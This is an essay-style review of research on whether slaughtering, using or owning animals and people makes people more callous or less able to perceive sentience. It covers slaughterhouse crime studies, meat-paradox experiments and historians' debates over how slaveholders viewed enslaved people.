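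The comparison industries are less reassuring for the raw number of arrests. Over the whole period, industrial laundering was the only one of the six industries whose growth went with a significant rise in total arrests, and it is hard to see why laundry work would make people violent. The paper's illustration of the effect size is also wrong. It says that 4,000 slaughterhouse workers would increase total arrests by about 2%, but the ratio it gives for 1994 to 1997 would compound to a sixfold increase, which is hard to believe of any factory.

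*The Psychological Impact of Slaughterhouse Employment* (Slade and Alleyne, 2021) reviewed 14 studies and found only one other that dealt with crime. *The Slaughterhouse, Social Disorganization, And Violent Crime In Rural Communities* (Jacques, 2015) examined 248 rural American counties, using data from 2000. The presence of a slaughterhouse was associated with 22% more arrests in total, 166% more arrests for rape and 90% more for offences against the family. There was no significant link with murder or other violent crime.

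These are big differences, but the one for rape may involve very few people. Half of the county records in the earlier study were for places with fewer than about 4,500 male residents. If police in a county that size arrested eight men for rape instead of three, arrests would rise by 167%. We also can't tell from a single year's figures whether a county had more crime before its slaughterhouse opened. Offences against the family fell in one study and nearly doubled in the other. Fitzgerald and colleagues point out that this police category covers only nonviolent offences, so it wouldn't include a man beating his wife.

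The economists Artz, Orazem and Otto studied 23 Midwestern and Southern states from 1990 to 2000 and concluded that growth in the meat industry had little effect on local crime rates (*Measuring the Impact of Meat Packing and Processing Facilities in Nonmetropolitan Counties*, 2007). They counted meat processing as well as packing, so some of the workers may only have cut up or packaged meat. That could hide an effect of killing animals, but the finding still casts doubt on the claim that the link between slaughterhouses and crime is well established.

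More recent evidence from Colombia suggests the opposite. A 2007 sanitary reform led to the closure of over 400 slaughterhouses, at different times in different places. *Slaughterhouse Closures and Reduced Crime Rates* (2025) compares crime in the affected municipalities with crime elsewhere between 2005 and 2024. Where every slaughterhouse closed, assault and theft fell significantly and stayed lower. This design is better than the American ones in one important respect, because the closures came from a national hygiene policy and not from anything to do with local crime.

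The fall in theft is puzzling, though, because work that brutalised a man might make him hit people more but would not obviously make him steal more. The closures could have reduced both crimes in some other way, for instance if cattle traders stopped coming to town with cash to spend on drink. *Deforestation, market linkages, and health* treats Colombian slaughterhouse closures as a shock to farming and production, which suggests they could have changed much besides the killing of animals.

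Neither of the American studies that linked slaughterhouses to arrests found a significant link with murder. Knight and Watson (2017) therefore go further than this evidence allows when they say, in *Was Jack the Ripper a Slaughterman?*, that communities with slaughterhouses are more likely to suffer the most violent crimes, which surely include murder.

### What else a slaughterhouse brings

When a large slaughterhouse opens in a small town, hundreds of strangers, many of them immigrants, may arrive within a year or two, and there may not be enough houses for them. The work injures people and pays badly, and many workers soon leave or lose their jobs. Sociologists who study fast-growing towns think that neighbours who don't know each other are worse at keeping order. Any of this could increase crime even if the work didn't involve killing animals.

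Migration and poverty are weaker explanations than they seem. According to NC State University, a study by Crowley and Lichter looked at small towns that grew quickly in the 1990s as Latino workers arrived, often for jobs in meat processing. Poverty and unemployment fell where the Latino population grew. Fruit and vegetable farming also brings poorly paid workers into rural areas. Charlton, James and Smith studied American counties from 1990 to 2016 and found that crime rates, including for violent crime, were lower when this work made up more of a county's employment. So an influx of low-paid workers doesn't always bring more crime, although people who come for a harvest may behave differently from people who settle.

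Policing may also change. A growing town often hires more officers, who then record more crime. Immigrants can also attract suspicion whatever they do. In 1994, a candidate for county attorney in Buena Vista County, Iowa, made the local slaughterhouse's hiring practices a main theme of his campaign and accused the company of "social pollution". He won the primary against a man who had held the office for 16 years. If the police shared his attitude, they might have arrested more immigrants even if immigrants behaved no differently.

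County figures also don't show who committed the crimes. If assaults double after a slaughterhouse opens, the attackers might be kill-floor workers, locals who resent the newcomers, or teenagers whose parents work nights. Arrests don't measure the loss of sympathy that worried Kant, either. A man could lose most of his sympathy for other people and never break the law, so the lack of a link with murder doesn't show that slaughtering animals leaves people unchanged.

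### What slaughterers feel

Interviews are better for learning about sympathy, though they have their own problems. For *Slaughtering for a living*, Victor and Barnard (2016) interviewed more than a dozen men who worked on the slaughter floor of a South African abattoir that could process 2,000 cattle a day.

The men remembered their first kill vividly. Some had shaken as they held the gun, and one had wanted to shut his eyes and run away. In the following months they had nightmares about cattle that wouldn't die or that chased them, and one man dreamed that a cow he had stunned asked him, "Why are you killing me?" Some were so ashamed of the job that they lied to girlfriends about where they worked.

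This distress counts against the simplest account of how killing animals makes people callous, which is that the killer feels a little less each time. A man who wakes up sweating because a cow looked at him still notices that cows can suffer, and that is why he is upset. If he then drinks too much and hits his wife, he is more like a traumatised soldier than Hogarth's Tom Nero. The carry-over claim could still be true of him, since he treats his wife worse than he would have in another job, but dulled sympathy would be the wrong explanation.

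Most of the men, however, said the distress faded. One who had pitied the first animal he killed now climbed into a pen and shot cows without feeling anything. The same man described a slaughterer who cut a colleague by accident, didn't apologise and went back to opening up cattle. Several talked about violence outside work. One said that he and others who stunned cattle hit their girlfriends or wives. Another said that the job could make a man beat his wife, assault children and kick animals, and that this had happened to him. These accounts sound like the hardening that Locke and Kant feared, but the change came after months of distress and may have been a way of coping with it.

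One man had hardened only at work. He found the blood very difficult for the first month but now played with it using his boot, yet he still couldn't look at a road accident. A colleague said that you could divide yourself into two lives and be a different person outside work. Doris would expect this if people's dispositions are mostly tied to particular situations, and it makes the invented butcher who is gentle at home more believable.

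We can't know from a few interviews how common any of this is. Victor worked in the abattoir's human resources section and dealt with disciplinary hearings, so the men may have been careful about what they told her, or may have hoped that describing their suffering would get them help. The slaughter floor had also horrified her when she first saw it. The men worked long hours, and some drank heavily or smoked cannabis, so it is hard to know how much of the violence to blame on the killing.

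Who takes these jobs and who stays in them may also affect the findings. Slade and Alleyne point out that slaughterhouses may attract people who already have antisocial tendencies, or who have few other options because of a criminal record. People who can't stand the work may quickly leave. One study in their review followed 296 American women, mostly Black workers in poultry processing, for five years. At the start, 46% had symptoms of depression. That rate fell over time, but so did the number of women still taking part. The women may have got used to the work, or the unhappiest ones may have dropped out of the study.

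Slade and Alleyne conclude that nobody can yet say whether slaughtering animals causes mental illness or crime. They recommend following slaughterhouse workers and a similar group of other local people over several years. Such a study would also be a reasonable test of Kant's prediction if the researchers measured sympathy as well as crime.

### Killing insects in a laboratory

Guilt about killing might even lead people to kill more. Andy Martens and colleagues tested this in 2007 with a machine that participants believed was grinding up live woodlice, though it didn't harm them. In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned people to put either one or five woodlice into the machine as practice, then gave everyone a short time to kill as many as they liked.

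People who had killed more in the practice round later killed more when the choice was theirs, but only if they had said they were at least a little similar to the animals. Martens and his colleagues think these people felt worse about the first killings, then killed more to convince themselves that killing wasn't wrong. In a later experiment, people who had already killed several animals felt better afterwards if they kept killing.

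In 2010, Martens and two colleagues tested whether people killed more later simply because practice had made them faster. They compared people who thought they had killed in the practice round with people who knew they had only simulated it. Believing that they had killed still made people kill more later. The study had the same lead researcher as the earlier work and used much the same method, so it isn't an independent replication.

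Because the researchers decided who killed more at the start, the results can't be explained by callous people choosing to kill more. The experiments also show how a slaughterer could be both distressed and hardened, since his guilt would give him a reason to decide that killing cattle doesn't matter. But they didn't test whether the effect carries over to people, because nobody in them did anything to another person. The results therefore support only something like the local claim, about the creatures being killed. The experiments also measured behaviour for just a few minutes, which tells us little about lasting character.

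### People who abuse animals

The link with violence towards people is much clearer for animal abusers than for slaughterhouse workers. In 1999 Arnold Arluke and colleagues compared the criminal records of 153 people whom an animal protection society in Massachusetts had prosecuted for deliberate cruelty with those of 153 neighbours of the same sex and about the same age. Of the abusers, 70% had committed at least one other crime, compared with 22% of the neighbours, and the abusers were about five times as likely to have a record of violence.

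Arluke and his colleagues concluded that animal abuse is usually one part of a wider pattern of antisocial behaviour. The animal abusers they studied were about four times as likely as their neighbours to have committed property crimes, and about three times as likely to have committed drug offences. Their cruelty to animals was no more likely to come before their violence towards people than after it. These findings count against the idea that cruelty to animals is training for cruelty to people, because we would then expect abusers to stand out mainly for violence and to have hurt animals first.

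Glenn Walters came to a similar view in 2013 after combining the results of many studies. He found that cruelty to animals was correlated with nonviolent crime about as strongly as with violent crime. The simplest explanation is that callous or impulsive people tend to hurt animals, hit people and steal, so the three go together even if none causes the others.

Arluke's evidence about the order of events is weaker than his evidence about the range of crimes, because court records leave out offences nobody was caught for. A man whose record starts with a bar fight at nineteen may have been torturing frogs since he was eight. Cruelty to animals could also make an already callous boy more callous, which would be hard to see by comparing him with his better-behaved neighbours. Arluke's findings are a strong reason not to use animal abuse as proof that carry-over happens, but they don't prove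 that it never does.

### People who own animals

Farmers are more relevant to the question of ownership, because they usually own their animals and profit from their deaths. According to Flinders University's *Meatworkers prone to violence, expert says*, Nik Taylor and Tania Signal surveyed 67 Australian farmers and meatworkers about their attitudes to animals and their tendency towards aggression. The meatworkers scored higher than the farmers for physical aggression, anger and hostility. They also scored above the general community and about as high as some groups of prisoners, while the farmers scored significantly below the general community.

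That is the opposite of what we would expect if owning animals and making money from them generally made people more aggressive towards other people. Killing also doesn't seem to explain the meatworkers' scores. Slade and Alleyne report that workers who handled carcasses were the most aggressive, followed by those on the kill floor. Staff who cut meat off the bone had worse attitudes to animals than staff who did the killing. But the survey included only 26 meatworkers, so each of these groups must have been very small.

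One weakness of comparing farmers with meatworkers is that farmers often run their own businesses, while meatworkers take orders on a production line. A boring job with a bad boss could make people angry even if it didn't involve animals. The survey also relied on self-reports, with no check on whether respondents had ever hurt anyone. And people who dislike animals may be less likely to take up farming, in which case we can learn little from the farmers' low scores about how owning animals affected them.

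Comparing farmers with hired stockmen would better isolate the effect of ownership, because both work with the same kind of animals and usually send them elsewhere to be slaughtered. If owning a herd makes people treat each other worse, farmers should become more callous than stockmen who started out much like them. Taylor's survey did record pet ownership, which was more common among farmers (76%) than meatworkers (54%), but having a pet made no significant difference to aggression in either group.

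## Whether people see less mind in beings they use

The perception claim is that owning a being makes the owner less able to recognise sentience. The low aggression scores of Australian farmers don't bear on this claim, because a farmer can be even-tempered with his neighbours and still notice less in his pigs than they would. Psychologists have run many experiments on how people judge the minds of animals they eat, and a few on how people judge the victims of killings by their own group, but few of the participants are likely to have owned the beings they judged. The experimenters also recorded what people said about a mind, which may differ from what they could detect.

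### Losing the ability and raising the bar

Suppose Nora, Pete and Olive watch hundreds of short films of cows walking and say after each one whether the cow is in pain. Pete and Olive own dairy herds, while Nora has never kept animals. Half of the cows have a painful hoof, which a vet confirmed by giving each one a painkiller and seeing her walk improve. The rest are healthy.

| | Lame cows called lame (hits) | Healthy cows called lame (false alarms) | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion |
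|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |
| Pete | 50% | 2.3% | 2 | 1 |
| Olive | 69% | 31% | 1 | 0 |

The last two columns come from signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar. It assumes that each film gives the viewer an impression of pain. The impression is stronger on average for lame cows, but it varies, so some healthy cows look worse than some lame ones. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations:

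d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

Here z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve. About 84% of the curve lies below the point one standard deviation above the average, so z(84%) is 1. Likewise, z(16%) is −1, z(50%) is 0 and z(2.3%) is −2. Nora's d′ is therefore 1 − (−1) = 2, Pete's is 0 − (−2) = 2, and Olive's is about 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1.

The criterion is how strong the impression has to be before the viewer says "pain". The usual measure is the average of the two z values with the sign reversed, which gives 0 for Nora and Olive and 1 for Pete.

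Pete can tell lame cows from healthy ones as well as Nora can, but he wants more evidence before he will call a cow lame. If someone paid him well for every lame cow he caught, he could match her results. Olive could not match them for any payment, because to catch 84% of the lame cows she would have to accept so little evidence that she also called about half of the healthy ones lame.

Counting missed cows would give the wrong answer about these two farmers, because Pete misses more than Olive. Overall accuracy wouldn't clearly separate them either, since Pete gets about 74% of the films right and Olive 69%.

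The perception claim would be true of people like Nora if owning cows turned them into people like Olive, but not if it turned them into people like Pete, who hasn't lost any ability. His cows may not be much better off for that, since he would leave half of the lame ones untreated. The local claim could still be true of him. The figures don't show whether he is hiding what he sees or sincerely doesn't think it amounts to pain.

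Pete might eventually become like Olive. A farmer who always dismisses faint signs of pain has little reason to look for them, and might get worse at noticing them. Researchers would have to test the same farmers over many years to find out.

The test also needs films with a right answer. A psychologist who asks people to rate, from one to seven, how much joy a cow can feel can't count their hits and false alarms, because there is no agreed right answer.

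### Why people might deny that animals have minds

Most people who eat meat also dislike the idea of hurting animals. Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian (2010), in *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status*, named this conflict the meat paradox. They drew on the much older theory of cognitive dissonance, in which people feel discomfort when their conduct conflicts with their beliefs and change one or the other to relieve it.

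Somebody who feels uncomfortable about eating beef could give it up, or he could decide that cows don't feel very much, which lets him keep eating beef and still believe he is kind to animals. This second response would be motivated denial of mind. We would expect it to make people more like Pete than Olive, because people usually demand more evidence against a conclusion they want to reach.

To test the idea, Loughnan and his colleagues asked some people to eat dried beef and others to eat dried nuts. Those who ate the beef felt less obliged to show moral concern for animals and gave a cow lower moral status. Eating beef only indirectly affected how much suffering they thought a cow could experience, so the experiment is better evidence about moral concern than about how much mind people see in animals.

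Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues (2012), in *Don't Mind Meat?*, reported three more studies with Australian students. In the first, 63 meat-eaters rated 32 animals on ten mental capacities. Five concerned experience (hunger, fear, pleasure, pain and rage) and five agency (self-control, morality, memory, recognising emotions and planning). The students also said whether they would eat each animal. The more mind they saw in an animal, the less willing they were to eat it (a correlation of −.42).

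In the second study, 66 meat-eaters saw pictures of a cow and a sheep standing in grass. They read that one animal would move to other paddocks and spend most of its time grazing, and that the other would go to an abattoir and become meat in supermarkets. They rated both animals from one to seven on fifteen capacities. The animal bound for pasture scored 4.30 on average, and the one bound for slaughter scored 4.08.

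The researchers also showed the pictures to 57 vegetarian students, who gave the two animals almost identical scores of 5.06 and 5.07. The theory predicts this, because vegetarians have no meat-eating to excuse. The gap between vegetarians and meat-eaters, about three quarters of a point, is much bigger than the effect of reading about the abattoir. But it is hard to interpret, since some people may have become vegetarians because they already believed that animals had rich minds. A motive to excuse eating meat also can't explain the whole pattern. Vegetarians and vegans credit animals in general with more mind than meat-eaters do, but they too give lower ratings to the kinds of animal that people commonly eat.

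In the third study, the researchers told 128 students that they were studying consumer behaviour and that anyone who continued might have to eat meat. Eight students left for the alternative task, which was to spend fifteen minutes crossing out the letter *e* in a passage. The rest, who had already rated a cow or a sheep, wrote an essay on how beef or lamb gets from the farm to the supermarket, with a bowl of apples and a plate of roast meat in front of them. Some expected to taste the meat afterwards, and others an apple. While the experimenters went to fetch plates, the students rated the animal whose meat was on the table.

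Among students who expected an apple, the average rating hardly changed, from 4.40 to 4.38. Among those who expected meat, it fell from 4.31 to 4.03. Everyone had agreed to eat meat and had just written about where it comes from, so the ratings most likely differed because the second group was about to eat it. These students are very unlikely to have lost the ability to recognise suffering while they waited for the food.

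The students whose ratings fell furthest were also in a slightly better mood than the others, which fits the idea that denying the animal's mind relieved their discomfort. But the correlation was only −.19, and the researchers didn't control how much each student's ratings fell. Reading about slaughter lowered people's ratings in the second study, but writing about it in the third didn't lower the ratings of students who expected an apple. To explain this difference, Bastian and colleagues suggest that the essay-writers could avoid words like "butchered", and that the apple gave them another way to relieve their discomfort. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

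### A larger test

Psychologists have often failed to replicate famous experiments, especially small ones on students. Jacobs, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food*, therefore repeated the first two of these studies with 959 American meat-eaters, whose average age was 40. They published their predictions and methods in advance, so they couldn't change the analysis to suit the results.

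Each person rated eight of 32 animals on the same ten capacities as before. Across the animals, the correlation between perceived mind and willingness to eat them was −.45 (95% confidence interval −.69 to −.12), very close to the original result.

But this correlation compares animals with each other, so it is weak evidence about differences between people. When Jacobs and colleagues averaged each person's ratings and compared people instead, the correlation was only −.06. People who were more willing to eat animals attributed barely less mind to them. The correlation across animals could also arise because people avoid eating animals they already think have rich minds, since they can believe a gorilla has a richer mind than a prawn without needing to justify what they eat.

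The link between edibility and mind also depends on which animals researchers choose. Possidónio and colleagues had Portuguese adults rate 120 animals and found no relationship between how edible an animal seemed and how much people thought it could think or feel. They point out that participants considered 70% of the animals unfit to eat, which may have hidden a relationship. Jacobs and colleagues say that the set contained too many mammals and birds, and both explanations may be right.

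The abattoir experiment is better evidence, because the researchers controlled what people read. The 959 Americans saw a cow and a lamb, one bound for pasture and the other for slaughter, and rated each on fifteen capacities. The animal bound for pasture averaged 4.81, and the one bound for slaughter averaged 4.66. Jacobs and colleagues report an effect size of *d* = 0.30, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.37, compared with 0.40 in the original study. The effect is almost certainly not due to chance, but it is small. The *d* of 0.30 is the average drop divided by how much the drop varied between people. Dividing instead by how much the ratings themselves varied between people gives an effect about half as large.

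Two features of the design make the result harder to interpret. First, everyone in both the original study and the replication rated the pasture animal first, so people might have given any second animal a slightly lower score. The vegetarians' steady ratings count against this, but there were only 57 of them. Second, the fifteen capacities included pride, wishes and planning as well as pain, fear and hunger, so the average could fall if people became more doubtful that a lamb can plan but remained just as sure that it can feel pain.

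Jacobs and colleagues didn't repeat the experiment with the roast meat, which best supports dissonance theory. *Meating of the Minds* (Tan, Bastian and Smillie, 2024) tested the theory in another way. If people deny animals' minds because loving meat conflicts with caring about animals, those who care most about animals should feel the most conflict and deny the most. The researchers had American meat-eaters choose a meat dish to cook that week, then rate a cow or pig standing in a field or going to slaughter.

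In the first of two studies by Tan and colleagues, with 311 people in the main analysis, neither feeling close to animals nor feeling empathy for them made a clear difference to how much a reminder of slaughter lowered the ratings, which is a problem for the theory. From both studies together, they concluded that denial was stronger in people who were more committed to eating meat, worse at managing their emotions, or less open to new ideas and experiences. The effect of commitment to meat fits the theory well, but people with that commitment might also be more likely to answer defiantly when a survey seems to criticise their diet.

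### Ignoring a mind without denying it

People may also admit that an animal has a mind but ignore this when they judge its moral standing. *Animals Like Us* (Choueiki, Geuens and Vermeir, 2021) describes research by Jared Piazza and Steve Loughnan on how much an animal's intelligence matters to people. Evidence of intelligence affected the moral standing that participants gave to tapirs and to an invented species, but it made no difference for pigs, which the participants ate. Someone who reasons this way accepts that pigs are clever, so he hasn't failed to perceive their intelligence or raised his criterion for recognising it, but he gives it no moral weight.

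The Portuguese ratings suggest that this is common. Possidónio and colleagues examined what predicts how acceptable people find killing an animal for human consumption. Edibility was by far the best predictor, with a standardised weight of 0.81, while the animal's capacity to feel had a weight of only −0.07. Asking whether an animal is edible is close to asking whether people may kill it for food, so edibility was bound to be a strong predictor. But if people could accept the killing only by denying that the animal felt anything, we would expect its capacity to feel to matter much more.

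Choueiki and colleagues also found that people were less willing to buy beef burgers when the packet had a sticker about cows' capacity to feel pain, partly because the sticker made them expect to feel guilty. It had more effect than cheerful stickers about cows' intelligence or friendliness. People who had lost the ability to recognise that cows suffer wouldn't respond like this. Their stated intentions are weak evidence of what they would do in a supermarket, but reasonable evidence that they understood the message.

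### Victims of one's own group

The same motive could affect how people see other human beings. In *Not quite human*, Castano and Giner-Sorolla (2006) studied how people respond to learning that their own group has killed large numbers of another. Participants read about cases such as the deaths of Native Americans after white settlers arrived. The researchers then measured how far participants credited the victims with emotions usually considered uniquely human, such as remorse or hope. Psychologists call the tendency to credit another group with fewer of these emotions infrahumanisation.

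Participants saw the victims as less human when they believed that their own group was responsible. Knowing that many of the victims had died did not produce this effect by itself, which suggests that participants were not simply thinking less of any group that had suffered a catastrophe. They also felt more collective guilt when their group was responsible, but the guilt was unrelated to how much humanity they denied the victims. Castano and Giner-Sorolla think that seeing the victims as less human helps people recover their peace of mind, and that people may do this while also supporting reparations.

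*What do I Care?*, which reports experiments in Chile and on the war in Bosnia, found a similar mixture. Reminding people of their own group's responsibility for harm increased their empathy for the victims by making them accept that responsibility, but it also reduced their empathy by leading them to credit the victims with fewer of the more complex emotions.

These experiments concern whether people see victims as fully human more than whether they see them as sentient. Like the experiments on power, they produced the animal form of dehumanisation, and someone can dehumanise victims in this way while being certain that they felt pain and terror. The participants were also judging victims of other people's actions, often from long ago. They couldn't undo the killings, so changing how they saw the victims was one of the few ways left to feel better. An owner has a stronger motive to think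 badly of the people he owns, because he is responsible for what is happening to them now, but unlike the participants, he can also stop it.

### Why pets are different

Pets are property in most legal systems. If owning a being generally made people see less mind in it, pet owners would think dogs and cats feel less than people without pets think they do.

Pet owners seem to see more mind in animals than other people do. Possidónio and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who lived with companion animals credited such animals with richer mental lives than other people did. In their own survey, pet owners rated animals' minds more highly in general and were less willing to eat animals or accept killing them. Even if a selection effect explains much of this, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that owning an animal makes people overlook its feelings, unless pet owners saw so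 much more mind in animals to begin with that they still see more after ownership has lowered their view.

But high ratings don't prove that pet owners perceive animals more accurately. A lonely man has a motive to overestimate his dog's mind, just as a meat-eater has a motive to underestimate a cow's. Bastian and colleagues cite research showing that people more readily see minds in animals when they want company. In signal detection terms, a doting owner may have lowered his criterion, meaning that he needs less evidence to see a mind and so has both more hits and more false alarms than other people.

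The psychologist Alexandra Horowitz gave an example of such a false alarm in 2009. Many owners say that their dog looks guilty when it has done something wrong. In Horowitz's experiment, owners forbade their dogs to eat a treat and then left the room. Horowitz sometimes misled them about whether the dog had obeyed. The dogs showed more of the "guilty" look when their owners scolded them, whether or not the dogs had eaten the treat, so the owners had mistaken a reaction to scolding for guilt.

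Some of the difference probably comes from real knowledge, though. A woman who has lived with a dog for ten years knows how it stands when its hip hurts, and a stockman who has spent as long with cows may know similar things about them, whatever he says about their inner lives in a survey. Owning an animal could therefore make someone better at seeing its pain and also give them a reason not to mention it.

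### Use or ownership

A farmer may own both a dog and a pig, and let the dog sleep in the kitchen but send the pig to slaughter. If he thinks the dog has the richer mind, ownership can't explain the difference, because he owns both. The explanation may be what he wants from each animal. He wants the dog's affection, which would be worthless to him if the dog felt nothing, but he wants the pig for its meat, and the taste doesn't depend on what the pig felt.

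The experiments on meat also suggest that use, rather than ownership, leads people to see less mind in animals. Both animals in the abattoir experiment lived on a farm and presumably belonged to a farmer, and only their fates differed. The participants owned neither animal, but thinking about one as meat was enough to lower their ratings of its mind.

The effect may not require people to use the animal themselves. Bratanova (2011) asked people to read about an animal in a distant country. Participants who read that the locals considered it food thought it less able to suffer than other participants did. Whether humans had killed the animal made no such difference. The participants had not harmed the animal and were never going to eat it, so they had little to excuse. They may have learned to associate food with not feeling much, in which case some of what looks like motivated denial is habit.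 The habit could still have begun as an excuse that many people shared.

Ownership might still matter indirectly, because it gives people a reason to use an animal and a profit to protect. In *Increased perception of the experience dimension of the animal mind*, Potocka and Bielecki (2023) had some of their 471 Polish participants read about the ability of cows and pigs to feel pain, fear and hunger. Others read about the animals' anger, joy, pleasure and personalities, and a control group read about colours. All the participants then imagined being a farmer with ten animals that would bring in 23,000 zlotys, and decided how much of that to spend on the animals' food, shelter and veterinary care and how much to keep as profit.

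When the texts led people to see more feeling in the animals, they were less inclined to profit at the animals' expense. Recognising pain, fear, hunger and thirst accounted for most of this effect, and reading about joy or personality as well made no further difference. Potocka and Bielecki infer that people play down animals' feelings before exploiting them, to make it easier, as well as afterwards, to excuse it. The experiment doesn't show this directly, because it only raised people's estimates of animals' feelings and never lowered them. The money was also imaginary, and everyone had just written a short social media post about their text, which may have led some of them to guess what the researchers hoped to find.

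If the result holds for real farmers, an owner who recognizes how much an animal feels loses money, while a hired stockman has less to lose by admitting that the pigs are miserable. Ownership would then be an additional cause of denial, but only for people who own animals for profit.

Rabbits would be useful for testing this, because people keep them both as pets and for meat. Researchers could show films of rabbits, some in pain and some not, to pet rabbit owners, meat rabbit farmers and the workers those farmers hire to look after the animals, and ask which rabbits were in pain. If the farmers and their workers did equally badly, use would be the more likely cause. If the farmers did worse than their workers, ownership would seem to matter too. Measuring d′ and the criterion separately would show whether anybody had become less able to detect pain or only needed stronger signs before reporting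 it.

None of the studies of meat-eaters did anything like this. They measured judgements, mostly on one occasion, and a judgement that changes when people are served roast lamb is not a lasting loss of ability. Bastian and colleagues suggest that people who repeatedly explain away an animal's feelings may eventually see it differently all the time, and so stop feeling any conflict. They think this might happen to butchers, who regularly see animals come to harm, and to farmers, who may think of animals mainly as commodities. But they didn't test either group, and their results came from students who probably had no experience of slaughterhouses.

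### What children learn

If adults learn to see less mind in the animals they use, children who have not yet learned this should judge animals differently. Matti Wilks and colleagues (2021) asked adults and children aged five to nine whether they would save people or animals in an emergency, varying the number of people and the number of dogs or pigs. Almost all the adults would save one human over even a hundred dogs or pigs. Children often chose several dogs over one person, and most would save ten pigs over one person.

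This suggests that people acquire much of their preference for humans as they grow up. But Wilks and colleagues asked participants whom to save and didn't ask them who can feel. The adults may have been just as sure as the children that a pig can suffer, and have learned only that human lives come first, which many philosophers would say is true. The researchers also didn't follow the same children as they grew up, but compared children with adults at one time, so part of the difference could be between generations.

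Even the children valued pigs less than dogs. Most of them had probably eaten bacon and met a friendly dog, but few can have owned a pig, so owning pigs was not usually why they preferred dogs.

Some American children in the youth organisation 4-H own a calf, lamb or pig, which they feed and groom every day for months, show at the county fair and then sell at auction for slaughter. The sociologists Colter Ellis and Leslie Irvine (2010) studied how these children cope with the sale. Many grow very fond of their animals and find it painful to part with them. Parents and other adults teach them to manage the grief, for example by thinking of the animal as livestock and not as a pet. The children also learn to comfort themselves by saying that the animal had a good life and served a purpose.

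This is closer to what the perception claim describes than any of the laboratory experiments, because the children own the animals, profit from selling them and repeat the experience. Yet the lesson is mainly about the children's own feelings. A girl who tells herself that her steer had a good life assumes that a steer's life can go well or badly for it. To win a ribbon, she also has to notice when the steer is ill or frightened, so raising it may make her better than most children at telling how cattle feel.

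She may be learning not to let what she knows affect what she does. That could harden her as the local claim predicts, even if she remained as good as Nora at spotting a lame cow. It could also be a reasonable way for a child to cope with something she has decided to do. Ellis and Irvine studied families who had chosen to join, and didn't compare the children with similar ones who kept their animals. They also didn't follow the children into middle age, so we can't tell whether a girl who cried over her first steer would still notice when one was afraid after she had sold several thousand.

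## Whether slaveholders failed to see humanity or saw it and exploited it

Children in 4-H seem to learn to set aside what they know about a steer's feelings, though they still know it. Historians and philosophers disagree about whether slaveholders did the same with people. Some think a planter could whip a man because he had come to see him as a kind of animal. Others think the planter knew the man was human and exploited his humanity. The perception claim is much more plausible if the first view is right.

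### People as animals

In 1856 the journalist Frederick Law Olmsted remarked to an overseer in the South that it must be disagreeable to punish slaves as he did. The overseer answered that he would mind killing one no more than killing a dog. The historian David Brion Davis begins *Some Meanings of Slavery and Emancipation*, the first chapter of a book he published in 2014, with this conversation. He asks whether such men literally took Black people for animals, and answers that they didn't, except perhaps in extreme cases and for short periods. He thinks they saw "animalized humans", people with all the appetites of animals but without the moral and rational capacities that humans admire. His argument runs roughly like this:

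1. Everyone has traits that people think of as animal, and many people fear and repress them in themselves.
2. White Americans projected an exaggerated version of these traits onto the people they enslaved, and felt more rational and self-disciplined by contrast.
3. Someone who sees a person in this way loses the respect and empathy that people normally feel for each other.
4. So white people could do things to slaves that they could not have done to people they saw as equals.

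The first two premises are hard to test because we can't find out what an overseer in 1856 was repressing. The third is more plausible, but it concerns what the overseer felt, not what he could detect. He told Olmsted what he would mind doing. He didn't say that slaves felt no pain, and his comparison to a dog suggests he thought they did, since people know that dogs feel pain.

The philosopher David Livingstone Smith at first described slaveholders as closer to being truly mistaken about what slaves were. *Dehumanization, Essentialism, and Moral Psychology* starts with a report by Morgan Godwyn, a seventeenth-century clergyman, that English colonists thought Africans looked human but were not. Smith explained this by arguing that people believe a hidden essence makes a thing what it is, whatever it looks like. A colonist who believed that Africans had a subhuman essence could therefore see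 that a man looked human, conclude that he was not, and feel fewer inhibitions about hurting him.

Godwyn did not accept the colonists' claim that Africans were not men. He pointed out that they taught Africans trades and trusted some to manage others. He wanted to baptise slaves, which many planters opposed because they feared that baptism would give slaves a claim to freedom. The planters therefore had a reason to deny that Africans were men whether or not they believed it.

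### What slaveholders relied on

The historian Walter Johnson thinks that talk of dehumanisation misleads people about slavery. We can put his argument in four steps:

1. Slaveholders wanted enslaved people to work, learn skills, have children and obey, and to show by their suffering how powerful their owners were.
2. Only beings who could think, want things, feel fear and understand humiliation could provide all of this.
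3. Slaveholders went about getting it deliberately, by teaching, manipulating, threatening and torturing people.
4. So slaveholders knew that the people they owned had these capacities.

Some of this is also true of a farmer's ox, which works, breeds and fears the whip, but an ox can't learn carpentry or understand an insult. Johnson argues that slaveholders depended on their victims "to bear witness" to their power. A master who humiliates a father in front of his children, for example, wants the man to know what is happening to him. Johnson therefore thinks the cruelties people call most inhuman best show that slaveholders knew their victims were human.

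Slaveholders may not always have wanted a witness. An overseer who whips a slow picker, for example, may only want more cotton by evening. But he still expects the whip to hurt, so he has not stopped recognising pain either.

Johnson also dislikes what the word "dehumanised" implies about enslaved people. If slavery took away their humanity, someone has to judge when they lost it and whether they ever got it back. Historians who keep saying that slaves preserved their humanity treat it as something that still needs proof. This objection is a good reason not to say that slavery made anyone less human, but it doesn't rule out saying that slaveholders *regarded* people as less than human, since that is a claim about slaveholders.

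A reply to Johnson in Boston Review considers the objection that oppressors have often set out to reduce people to animals, as Davis and the historian Karl Jacoby have described. It argues that historians can study the oppressors' language without adopting it. The objection may even support Johnson's argument, because an owner who has to work at turning a man into an animal evidently doesn't think the man is one already.

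Manisha Sinha, a historian of abolition, agrees with Johnson in another Boston Review response that writers use "dehumanization" too loosely. She traces the comparison of slaves with animals and tools back to Aristotle, and says defenders of slavery were fond of it. She complains that Johnson leaves out resistance and never uses the word. She also thinks he is wrong to dismiss human rights as a bourgeois idea, because abolitionists appealed to human rights against slavery long before the United Nations did.

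Sinha's point about resistance also supports Johnson's argument with evidence he didn't use. In Johnson's account, slaves' minds appear mainly as something for owners to exploit, but enslaved people also used their minds against their owners, who had to take precautions. When slaveholders advertised for runaways in newspapers, they often described the runaways' intelligence accurately, warning readers that a man was artful, spoke well, or could write and would probably forge a pass.

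### Cruelty that needs a human victim

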